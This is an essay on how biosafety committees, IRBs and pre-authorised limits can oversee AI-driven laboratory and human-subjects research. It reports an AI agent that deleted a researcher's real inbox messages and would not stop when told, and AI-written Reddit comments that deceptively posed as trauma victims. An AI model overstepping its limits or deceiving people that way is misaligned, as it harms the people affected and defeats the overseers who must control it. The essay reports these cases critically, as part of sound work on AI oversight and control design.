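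All this depends on someone recognising the change in time. In July 2025, the biosafety committee at Rosalind Franklin University (2025) learned that a scientist had begun using bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that were not in her approved protocol. A reviewer judged the risk low and let her continue without an amendment or a vote. That was probably sensible, and a distant agency might have taken weeks to reach the same decision. But the work had already started when the committee heard about it, and a self-driving laboratory could make dozens of unplanned changes overnight.

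The investigator could prevent this by listing the permitted plasmids, viruses and volumes in the protocol and blocking the software from choosing anything else. Someone would then have to judge whether the block works, and biosafety committees may lack the expertise. For certain kinds of research, the draft requires members who understand animal containment or environmental risk. It does not require anyone who understands software or automation, although a committee can bring in outside experts. Requiring someone with that knowledge for AI-driven campaigns would be a modest addition to the draft, at least for institutions that can find such a person.

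AI-designed biological material can also be difficult to assess. Under the draft, reviewers of an organism built from several sources would look first at the risk group of each source, then at what the genetic sequences do, and finally at whether they could be more dangerous in combination. But a protein that an AI system designed from scratch may have no source organism. Reviewers would then have to rely on its predicted function, and that prediction may come from the same kind of software that designed the protein.

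### Can the committees keep up?

Indiana University's Bloomington campus shows how much time delegation might save. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* covers the year to June 2024. The typical (median) times from start to finish, apparently in days, were:

| Type of submission | Full committee | Biosafety officer |
|---|---|---|
| New protocol | 57 | 26 |
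| Amendment | 39 | 4 |

Biosafety officers completed 189 of the 196 amendments. Those 189 presumably involved work that the Guidelines did not require the committee to approve, and were probably simpler, so the method of review is not the only reason for the difference.

The gap would still matter for a campaign. If a six-round campaign like GPT-5's needed an amendment before every round after the first, the five amendments would take 20 days through a biosafety officer at Indiana's typical speeds. Through the full committee they would take 195 days, which is longer than GPT-5's six-month project.

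Some of the delay is outside the committee's control, so more frequent meetings would help less than the total approval times suggest. New protocols that went to the full committee at Indiana took an average of 88 days, but review accounted for only 39 of them. Iowa State University, whose committee meets monthly, reports that approval takes four weeks on average and depends partly on how complete the application is and how quickly the investigator answers questions.

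Staffing is harder to fix. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs* reports that 57 percent of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86 percent for animal care committees and 85 percent for institutional review boards. Committee members also have limited time, and UMass Dartmouth caps the number of items on each agenda to keep the workload reasonable. Respondents to ABSA International's surveys complained of very small budgets and of full committee reviews for trivial changes, such as a new gene in a familiar low-risk virus. One respondent said a committee chair had estimated that staff or individual members could handle 75 percent of their institution's cases.

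Under the draft, the full committee would no longer have to review many of these cases, but committees would have more hazards to review, new reporting duties and more documents to publish. Institutions that already review all biological hazards should end up with less work, while those that have done only what NIH required could end up with more. The draft offers guidance but no dedicated money.

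Software might help with some of the checking. One ABSA International respondent proposed a national online tool into which researchers would enter an agent's properties, such as whether it could spread through the air. The tool would return a minimum biosafety level that the institution could not lower. An AI system could also compare each new batch of experiments with the approved protocol and alert a biosafety officer to differences. A committee should first try any such tool on past cases and count the hazards it misses.

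### The committee's employer

A biosafety committee belongs to the institution that receives the grant, owns the robots and wants the results. One ABSA International respondent, a university biosafety officer for ten years, compared this to leaving "the foxes to guard the hen house", because the same official may both recruit star scientists and oversee compliance.

The draft partly addresses this problem by barring members from reviewing projects in which they take part or have a financial or other conflict of interest, and by requiring institutions to publish the committee's minutes and incident reports. Institutions have already begun publishing minutes under the current rules. Rockefeller University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* covers meetings since June 2025, and outsiders can read about Rosalind Franklin's bacteriophages in that university's posted minutes. But the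 conflict rule covers only individual members and doesn't address the pressure on a whole committee when its employer has spent heavily on an automated laboratory. The draft also keeps the existing minimum of two outside members, whom the others can outvote.

How much this matters depends on who would be harmed. If a robot spills a culture of human cells, the people most at risk are the institution's own staff, whom it has good reason to protect. It has much less reason to protect the people who would be harmed by an outbreak beyond the campus. It therefore makes sense to let local committees decide on the cell-culture campaign and to keep a federal check on the most dangerous agents, roughly as the draft does.

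### Learning from accidents and near misses

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse of AI in biology and paid too little attention to accidents. It notes that laboratory accidents have long caused harm, in both legitimate research and weapons programmes. It adds that AI is helping more people attempt advanced biological work, which may increase the total number of accidents, and that AI may spread this work to hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that have little biosafety capacity and operate at the margins of regulation.

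Accident records can directly support the first observation, but the other two are partly forecasts. More experiments will produce more accidents unless the accident rate falls enough to compensate. Automation could lower the rate by keeping people away from needles and infectious droplets, or raise it by letting faults continue unnoticed.

Better records would help settle the matter, and GovAI wants a central registry of incidents and near misses that covers AI-enabled work and sorts events into common categories. The draft NIH policy would partly provide this. Institutions would have to notify NIH within 24 hours of serious incidents, including possible releases caused by equipment failure at the two highest biosafety levels, even if the backup systems worked. They could also send confidential reports of near misses to a new National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center. NIH could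 not use those reports to punish institutions unless someone caught an infection or material escaped into the environment.

Much would still go unrecorded. If a robot dropped a plate of low-risk cells and staff cleaned it up properly, the laboratory would generally not have to report it. The draft reporting form from NIH (2026) includes equipment and mechanical failure, which would cover a broken robot arm. A robot that works as designed while carrying out a dangerous instruction from an AI system is harder to fit into that category. A useful registry would record whether the software or the staff made each decision. It would also record how many experiments ran without trouble, which is needed to calculate an accident rate.

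GovAI's other three priorities are:

- biosafety certification or assurances as a condition of access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities, and to other controlled tools
- attention to biosafety standards when insurers, grant-makers and investors decide whom to support
- containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which experiments must stop for review

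The first two could reach companies that NIH's rules do not. A start-up with no federal grant may still need insurance, investors and access to a leading AI model. For universities, the certificate might be the biosafety assurance in the draft policy, which NIH would approve for up to four years. It would show that the institution had a working committee and proper procedures, but not that a particular experiment was safe. It also could not control models that anyone can download.

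A small company without its own committee could qualify by hiring an outside one, which the draft already recognises as an option. That would give hobbyists and start-ups access to expertise they lack, but the committee would depend on fees from the laboratories it reviews.

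## How ethics boards review AI that studies people

Software can change a study after an institutional review board (IRB) has approved it, a problem biosafety committees also face. A problem specific to IRBs is that their authority depends on a legal definition of research on people, and a good deal of AI work on human data and behaviour falls outside that definition.

### When a study needs an IRB

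Federal departments that pay for research on people mostly follow a shared regulation, the Common Rule. It covers research that those departments conduct, support or regulate. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a study counts as research on human subjects if it meets three tests:

- It is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge".
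- It concerns living individuals.
- The investigator either gets information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with those people, or obtains, uses, analyses or generates private information or samples that identify them.

Some of these terms are broad. Interaction includes communication, so a chatbot that interviews volunteers counts. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research, which would cover an app that varies what its users see. Software arguably "generates" private information if it works out from a named patient's other records that she is probably pregnant, even though nobody collected that information.

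When a hospital lets software adjust its appointment reminders just to run its clinics better, the work usually falls outside the definition of research. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for IRBs from a research centre on clinical trials, warns that the work can become research if the staff intend to apply the lessons more widely.

A federally funded study that is not exempt cannot start until the institution has certified that an IRB approved it. The University of Iowa's *NIH Reminder of Requirement for Certification of IRB Approval* (2026) reports that in February 2026 NIH reminded applicants that it requires the final approval date for every protocol in a project and will not accept pending or conditional approvals. This requirement is hard to meet when later protocols depend on what an AI system finds first, but NIH can make the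 award and forbid work with participants until the approval arrives.

### Exempt, expedited and full-board review

How closely a board reviews a study depends mainly on whether the risk is "minimal", meaning no greater than the risks of daily life or a routine medical or psychological examination.

| Route | What qualifies | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Listed categories, such as ordinary classroom research, brief and harmless behavioural experiments, and some reuse of existing data | Usually IRB office staff, who confirm the exemption; a few categories need a limited check by a board member |
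| Expedited | Minimal-risk studies of kinds on a federal list, and minor changes to approved studies | The chair or an experienced member |
| Full board | Other studies, including any with more than minimal risk | The members at a meeting |

Under the federal code, as reproduced in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), a reviewer on the expedited route can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. Since 2018, expedited studies have generally not needed a yearly review. An adaptive study approved this way might therefore run for years without anyone on the board looking at it again, unless the investigator asks for a change.

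According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), boards can waive informed consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the research would not be practicable without the waiver.

### What falls outside

Suppose a university team removes the names from a million hospital records and lets an AI system search them for unexpected links between drugs and illnesses. The system chooses the hypotheses, tests them and writes up the results. If nobody on the team can readily tell who the patients are, the study legally has no human subjects, so it doesn't even need an exemption from review.

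The word "readily" is the weak point, because software that combines several datasets may identify people whom a human analyst could not. The MRCT Center suggests that boards ask whether data are "linkable" to a person, instead of relying only on the removal of identifiers. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification. In August 2025, the University of Washington revised its own interpretation of "human subject", so some AI studies of de-identified data now need IRB review there but might not at another university.

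Public posts raise a similar difficulty because people who write on an open forum may not expect researchers to study them, but the law is usually read as not treating their posts as private information. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, a 2021 study of research using Reddit data found that only 13.9 percent of the papers mentioned an ethics board or a related term. Some of the others may have had a review and not reported it.

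AI research can also harm people who never took part. Suppose the system that searched the hospital records produces a rule for deciding which patients get a follow-up scan, and the rule works badly for a small ethnic group. Future patients from that group would be at risk. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of using a study's findings among the study's risks. This could stop boards from weighing harm to communities, as Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady point out in *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a chapter of an NIH-supported textbook on clinical trials. They suggest that investigators assess the risks to society themselves and commit to reducing them.

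The restriction sensibly prevents a board from blocking a study because its members dislike the policies that the findings might support. But it was easier to defend when years usually passed between a finding and its use, whereas a hospital can now put a new prediction rule into its software within weeks.

The largest gap is in private research that the FDA does not regulate. A sponsor or journal may still insist on review, as the newsletter article *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026) notes, but a journal's requirement only affects companies that plan to publish. State law can also add protections. Otherwise, a company that pays for its own experiment on how chatbots change its customers' opinions may not need anyone's approval.

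### What three universities now ask

Universities can require researchers to explain what the AI does, though they can't change the federal definitions. The University of Washington now requires a supplementary form for certain medical studies. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* explains the questions the university has added to its standard application. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) introduced a separate form as a pilot.

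| | University of Washington | University of Michigan | Northeastern University |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use since | August 2025 | May 2026 | September 2025 |
| Studies covered | Those led by medical school researchers that recruit the university's patients or use its medical data | Human research in which AI interacts with participants, analyses research data or informs study activities | Human research that uses AI systems, including exempt studies |
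| Main questions | Stage of development, and plans to deal with error, bias, privacy and opaque decisions | Which tools, what data go in and out, whether the system adapts, and who checks its output | Risks such as bias and invented output, and how participants will learn about the AI |
| When the AI changes | A new application or modification for each stage of development | IRB approval before any change to AI use | A form when an existing study adds AI |

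Washington demands the most. Its IRB reviews only one stage of an AI system's development at a time, so a team cannot use a single application to get permission both to build a diagnostic tool and to use it on patients. Northeastern's form is meant to collect information at the start and does not change the review standards. Michigan lets researchers answer "no" when asked about AI use if they use it only for tasks such as drafting documents or taking meeting notes, which keeps trivial uses out of the review queue.

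Washington and Michigan also want the consent form to describe the AI's role and the chance that it will make mistakes. Washington asks researchers to say whether the system is fixed or keeps learning during the study, and to consider whether participants should consent again if the risks change. Neither university gives a general rule for how much an adaptive system may change under a single approval.

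Better questions help only if reviewers can judge the answers. The techinhsr newsletter describes a "significant capacity and AI literacy gap" in IRBs and research compliance offices. Washington addresses this by bringing in AI specialists for most studies beyond the earliest stage. A small college may have none, and it may get the most complicated proposals from companies that will not disclose how their software works.

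### Matching review to a project's stage

Washington took its approach largely from two proposals for reviewing AI in stages. The MRCT Center's framework, published in June 2025, came from a task force of hospital and university staff, drug and technology companies, and WCG, whose staff include IRB chairs. It begins with seven questions:

1. Is the activity research?
2. Does it involve human participants?
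3. Is the AI an intervention, or a tool for running the study?
4. What does the protocol explain about the algorithm's origin and intended use?
5. Has anyone analysed its risks?
6. Is the study exempt?
7. Does it pose more than minimal risk?

A "no" to either of the first two questions generally ends the review. Transcription software gets a short set of questions about research administration, while software that influences treatment gets a longer review. A study that poses more than minimal risk goes to the full board.

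The framework then divides development into discovery, translation and deployment. In discovery, researchers might use old records to train a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In translation, the program would make predictions about current patients, but their doctors would not see them. In deployment, doctors would see the warnings and could act on them. The first two stages mostly put privacy at risk, and Washington expects to use expedited review for most such studies. In deployment, a false alarm could lead to the wrong treatment, so the full board is more likely to review studies at that stage.

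*Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three-stage idea and matches the review to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. According to techinhsr, which shares its name with an organisation Eto belongs to, the February 2026 version extends the model to social and behavioural research. A reviewer identifies which stage a project has reached, which risks apply now and which must wait for a later review.

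This is clearly better than asking a board to imagine every future use of an algorithm still in early development. But the agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Eto and her co-author Mark Lifson served on the MRCT task force, whose framework credits their earlier white paper for the three phases, and Washington cites both the framework and the white paper.

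Adaptive software fits the stages less well, because a program that keeps learning from patients while doctors use it is in discovery and deployment at the same time. For such systems, the MRCT Center wants the board, investigator and sponsor to agree in advance on what would send the study back for review, such as a fall in accuracy, and what would make the team return to an earlier version of the software.

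The law also limits what the model can achieve. Eto and colleagues observe that AI shifts risk from research participants to the larger populations affected by its decisions. A staged review can let the board review a project again before deployment, but under the Common Rule the board still should not consider the long-range effects on those populations.

### The European guidelines

Europe has dealt with some of this by advising researchers. On May 8, 2026, the European Commission issued the current, third version of this advice, *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026). ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines on responsible use* (2026) describes the revision as limited and technical. The guidelines are not binding and cover only generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content.

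They hold researchers responsible for whatever the AI produces and ask them to disclose any "substantial" use. Developing hypotheses or interpreting data can count as substantial, though correcting grammar does not, so researchers would need to disclose the AI in most AI-driven experiments. Researchers should also keep other people's personal data out of external AI systems unless they have those people's consent and a clear purpose for using the data, although a footnote allows for other legal grounds. Funders should ask applicants what role generative AI will have in the proposed research.

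The recommendations are for researchers, research organisations and funders, not ethics committees, an omission that techinhsr also noticed. A committee could use the guidelines to decide what information to request, but not whether to approve a chatbot study. A separate draft from the European Data Protection Board, which opened for comment in April 2026, lists adherence to ethical standards among the signs of genuine scientific research and mentions committee review in that context. As techinhsr explains, the draft does not make such review compulsory everywhere.

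### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

An experiment at the University of Zurich shows what can happen when a committee sees the problems but can only give advice. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI systems wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and the researchers did not tell users that AI had written them.

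Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another AI system read users' posting histories and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, to make the comments more persuasive. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces that system's prompt, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told the AI not to worry about ethics or privacy.

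The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024. It was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post. According to the university's statement to 404 Media, the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers three pieces of advice:

- justify the approach better
- inform participants as much as possible
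- comply fully with the platform's rules

The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead on a forum that banned undisclosed AI comments. In a note quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. They wrote that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read every comment before posting to make sure it was not harmful.

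The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after complaining to the university. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them.

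If this had been a federally funded study in the United States, it would have needed an IRB's permission to proceed without participants' consent. The researchers' argument that disclosure would ruin the experiment addresses only one of the three conditions for a waiver. The other two would have been much harder to meet. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that manipulating people through deception was "low risk". The forum's rules also showed that its members did not want AI comments. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst argues for a stricter standard in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), saying that participants provide a service and must know about even low risks.

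An American board could have issued a binding refusal, but that power would not have helped if a private company had run the same experiment with its own money. Companies can sometimes study persuasion without using unwitting subjects. For example, the moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

The case also weakens the common reassurance that a person checks everything the software produces in an AI experiment. The Zurich researchers did check the comments for harm, but the main objection was to the deception, which they had designed themselves.

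### AI-written papers at a workshop

Another team tested AI on experts' usual work, but told the experts first. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code to test them, and drafts a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

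The AI ran its experiments entirely on computers, with no participants. The people under study were the workshop's reviewers, who would spend time judging papers written by AI. The team obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's IRB and permission from the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. The team also decided beforehand to withdraw the papers regardless of the reviews.

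Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that there were 43 papers in all, and that the team submitted only three to avoid overburdening the reviewers. One of the three received an average score of 6.33, above the usual level for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

The disclosure was partial because telling reviewers which papers came from AI would have spoiled the test. The Zurich researchers faced a similar difficulty, and they could have asked the forum's moderators whether a general warning to users would be acceptable. The moderators might well have refused, as the workshop organisers could have.

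Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, also announced that ICLR workshops had accepted their AI-generated studies. They had not told the conference's leaders beforehand, according to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025). Critics accused them of using volunteer reviewers' labour for publicity. The burden on each reviewer was small, but the companies could easily have asked first.

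### When software changes the study

Suppose a university team has a federal grant to test ways of helping people stop smoking. Its ethics board approves three treatment arms: daily text messages, weekly conversations with a chatbot, and both together. Software writes the recruitment emails and revises them based on who replies. It also assigns more of the new participants to whichever arm is working best.

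Under the Common Rule, investigators must keep to the approved plan until the IRB approves a change. The only exception is a change needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The regulation does not list which changes are minor, so boards would differ on some of these cases:

| What the software does | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Chooses among ten emails that the board has read | No amendment |
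| Moves participants towards the better arm by a formula in the protocol | No amendment |
| Writes a new email with the same facts and the same offer | Minor amendment, unless the board approved rules for writing new ones |
| Raises the payment for taking part | Amendment, with attention to undue pressure on poorer people |
| Leaves a known risk out of the consent information | Amendment, which the board should refuse |
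| Adds an arm with nicotine patches | Amendment, probably to the full board |
| Stops an arm because participants report severe distress | Immediate stop, then a report to the board |

The first two cases need no amendment because the board has already judged every email and treatment a participant might receive. The software is carrying out the approved plan, so the board has met its duty to review changes. Adaptive clinical trials have worked this way for years, using a formula to shift patients between treatments as results come in.

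That reasoning is much weaker when the software can write anything. A board that approves "emails generated by a language model" has approved a method without seeing the messages, so it can't judge whether they are honest or put pressure on someone who is ill. Calling the procedure "adaptive" in the protocol doesn't remove the duty to review what it produces.

Reviewing each message separately could also miss unfair recruitment. Suppose the software learns that young men reply more often to jokes, and gradually makes all its emails funnier. Each email might be harmless, but after a few months the study could have hardly any older women in it. Boards must check that participants are selected fairly, so they would need to see who is being recruited over time as well as what the messages say.

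An advance approval can deal with most of this if it is specific enough. The board could approve statements about risks and payment that the software may not alter, a list of forbidden claims, and a range for the share of participants in each arm. A member of the research team could check new emails for dishonesty and pressure, as well as offensive language, before they go out. The board could also require a report after the first 50 participants, with a sample of messages and a breakdown of who joined. This version of pre-authorised limits would be particularly useful in an expedited study that has no yearly review.

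The protocol should also name the version of the language model, because the supplier may replace it during the study, and the new version could write quite different messages from the same instructions. Michigan requires the IRB to approve changes to AI use in advance, which would seem to cover a switch the researchers plan. To comply when the supplier makes the switch, the team would need to fix the version by contract or pause the messages until someone has tested the new one.

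## The case for approving limits in advance instead of each experiment

GPT-5's protein project tested more than 36,000 mixtures. If a reviewer had spent two minutes approving each one, it would have taken 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work, which is longer than the six months the project's six rounds took. Approving whole plates would be faster, but two minutes for a plate of 78 recipes leaves about a second and a half per recipe.

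With pre-authorised limits, people would approve a campaign's boundaries once, and the equipment would stop if the AI system made a choice outside them. A reviewer could spend a 40-hour week on the boundaries and use only a thirtieth of the 1,200 hours.

### What frequent approval does to attention

The clearest figures on hurried approval come from software, where AI agents ask programmers for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is little evidence of careless approval. But the company also tested 1,053 paid users of the tool by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent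 early in a session and only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these numbers to support a feature that replaces the requests with an automatic check. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than a chemist standing next to a reactor. Still, other work describes the same decline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed, long before anything fails. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling exercise, not a study of people, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. With 300 requests to review instead of five, a reviewer may approve the one that matters without reading it carefully.

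People seem to look more carefully at plans than at single requests. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans the tool presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

Rules set in advance can also fail. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group that set rules.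 That group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which meant participants still had to make those decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 on the spot.

Fatigue had little time to build up over only 18 actions, so the study was an easy test for case-by-case approval. It does show that a limit has to settle the decision in advance. A list of permitted solvents would do this, but a rule to "ask the chemist about unusual solvents" would bring back the original problem.

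### What the approval must fix

An advance approval for a laboratory campaign needs to set:

- the permitted materials, with a maximum quantity for each experiment and for the whole campaign
- operating conditions, such as temperature, pressure and the speed at which one substance enters another
- total spending, including machine time
- a date on which the approval lapses
- who may change the limits, and how
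- the events that pause the campaign and the events that end it
- the records that the system must keep and cannot edit

Limits approved in advance also need a default for any action they don't cover. Le Cong, a Stanford scientist who develops AI for laboratories, told the biotechnology news outlet GEN that he recommends telling an AI system that "any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval". Cong thinks fully self-driving laboratories are a bad idea. He wants scientists to set the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and AI to carry out the work.

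The default is sensible, but a written instruction is a weak way to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. In a laboratory, the limits should be enforced by software or hardware that the AI system cannot change. This is the main difference from ordinary biosafety approval, which also covers a range of work in advance but relies on people to stay within it.

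Limits on materials and temperatures will not reveal every problem. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among what can ruin a sound biological experiment. Some stop conditions should therefore depend on results. For example, a limit on the variation between copies of the same recipe would have paused GPT-5's early rounds until staff had fixed the stock solutions.

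### An agent that cannot reach the instrument

The most concrete test of this approach is the oxidant campaign in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, by a team based at the University of Toronto. The researchers tested which of six oxidant systems, at which of four strengths, turned the most of a simple starting chemical into a dye. People prepared 28 wells on one plate by hand, including four controls. An AI agent then chose which well to measure next with an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and identifies them by mass.

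The agent drafts the campaign's limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the wells it may use, the volume of each injection into the instrument and the maximum number of injections. A researcher approves them once and separately switches on the agent's permission to act. Every later request goes through three sets of checks:

1. The agent's own server compares the request with the approved limits.
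2. A database service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the project.
3. The computer beside the instrument confirms that the method is on an approved list and that the instrument is free.

The agent cannot approve a campaign, pick an unlisted well, exceed the budget or edit the log of its own actions.

The agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It made 465 software calls in the main campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. One was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had switched on permission. The rest were housekeeping errors, such as queuing the same well twice or requesting an instrument that was busy. The limits worked against these ordinary mistakes, but the campaign didn't test them against dangerous requests because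 the agent made none.

Of the 28 wells, 26 gave usable data. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength made the most product, and the next three oxidant systems made at most about 8 percent as much, although each condition had only one well.

The researcher had told the agent to measure every well, so the campaign did not show whether it could make good choices with only a few measurements. The team then replayed the stored data 23 times through a simulated instrument, which revealed each well's result only when the agent selected it. With one or two injections, the agent never found the best condition. With four, it succeeded in two replays out of three, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It usually reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. That would save nearly two hours of instrument time, but random order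 is a weak baseline, and the team did not compare the agent with standard optimisation software.

The spending limit also changed how the agent searched. When the agent had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and did not reach the best well until the 21st. This was a single replay and may not be typical, but it suggests that a generous budget can make a campaign slower as well as more expensive.

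The most useful finding for reviewers was that the software had no procedure for amending an approved campaign. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30, and the new limit went into the campaign record without going through the approval step. The change made no difference this time because the campaign used exactly 20 injections. With a toxic material, the same gap would make the original approval almost worthless.

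Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It blocks new requests but lets an injection already under way finish, which is acceptable for a short measurement but would not help with an overheating reactor. The paper also describes its own checks as "operational rather than chemical", meaning that they control which requests reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

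### Safety layers between the planner and the equipment

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a design from several Chinese research institutions, is intended to add that physical judgement. Its premise is that a language model can write a valid instruction that is dangerous to carry out, so it separates a laboratory into three layers. The AI system plans experiments in the top layer. A "safety kernel" in the middle layer allows or blocks each step according to limits that safety engineers and compliance officers define. The bottom layer controls the equipment and blocks commands that break its own simpler limits.

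The middle layer represents the state of the laboratory as a set of numbers, such as temperatures, pressures and the amount of each material in stock. Each limit is a function of those numbers that must not exceed zero. For a ceiling of 80°C, the function is the temperature minus 80. A state is permitted only if it satisfies every limit.

Before each step, the system logs the request, reserves the equipment and simulates what will happen. It runs the step only if the simulation stays within the limits, then confirms that the result matches the prediction. The simulation has to cover the whole step, because a mixture can end at a safe temperature after passing through a dangerous one. In the paper's example, the AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once, and the system rejects the step because the simulation predicts a spike to 300°C. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop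 by drop over 30 minutes, which passes.

The bottom layer uses a technique from control theory called a control barrier function. The idea is that the remaining safety margin may shrink only in proportion to its size. With an 80°C ceiling, the rule could be:

rate of heating ≤ γ × (80 − current temperature)

The engineers choose the constant γ. If it is 0.1 per minute, the rule lets the mixture warm by at most 4 degrees a minute at 40°C, by 1 degree a minute at 70°C, and not at all at 80°C. If the AI system commands faster heating, the controller substitutes the closest allowed rate.

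This guarantee holds only when the controls are strong enough to counteract the hazard. If a reaction makes heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, the temperature will pass 80°C whatever the controller does. The simulation has to predict that case, which requires an accurate model of the reaction.

*Safe-SDL* bases its argument that these layers are necessary on published results from LabSafety Bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI models recognise laboratory hazards and choose safe responses. It reports no model tests of its own. None of the models in the benchmark's original evaluation scored above 70 percent on identifying hazards. Newer models may well do better, but these results are a good reason not to make the planning model responsible for safety.

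The benchmark doesn't show that the layers work, because it measures answers to questions, not whether a safety kernel intercepts a bad command. *Safe-SDL* describes existing laboratory systems with similar features and presents the catalyst example as a documented intervention. But it leaves deployment results to a future version, so its detailed design has little measured performance to support it so far.

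The design also lets a laboratory move to a higher level of autonomy, typically after hundreds of consecutive operations without an incident. After an incident, the laboratory automatically drops back until staff have found the cause and confirmed the fix. Automatic demotion is a good idea because nobody has to argue for it while a grant deadline approaches. The promotion rule is weaker because even 300 operations without an incident are statistically compatible with a true incident rate of about one in 100. That rate might be acceptable for salt water spills but not for toxic gas leaks.

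### Physical autonomy in stages

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* describes a more cautious, four-stage plan for BLAZE, a research system. BLAZE's developers argue that an AI system's growing ability does not by itself justify giving it more authority.

| Stage | What the AI system may do | Evidence required | What people approve | What stops it |
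|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Review literature, write code, run simulations | Traceable sources, code, data and results | Scope, claims, spending and release | Failed validation, or a breach of permissions or spending limits |
| D1 | Check protocols without moving equipment | D0 records, expert review, hazard analysis and an offline rejection test | The protocol and the move towards physical work | An unresolved hazard or a mismatch with the instrument |
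| D2 | Operate approved tools under supervision | A validated protocol, calibration, tested safety cut-offs, anomaly detection and spending caps | Every run and its limits | An anomaly, a breached limit or a missing confirmation |
| D3 | Adapt low-risk experiments within pre-authorised limits | Repeated D2 evidence and an independent safety review | The limits and any exceptions | A breached limit, drift, a safety alarm or unfamiliar conditions |

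Evidence from one instrument or class of hazard does not count towards another. A system that has safely measured dyes for a year would have to start collecting evidence again before it could handle a flammable gas. This is slow, but it keeps people from trusting a system in general because of its record in one area.

People still approve every run at D2. Only at D3 can runs proceed without individual approval, and only for low-risk work. The plan does not define "repeated" evidence, so an institution would have to decide whether that means 20 runs or 2,000. BLAZE is at D0 and controls no laboratory equipment, so the later stages are untested proposals.

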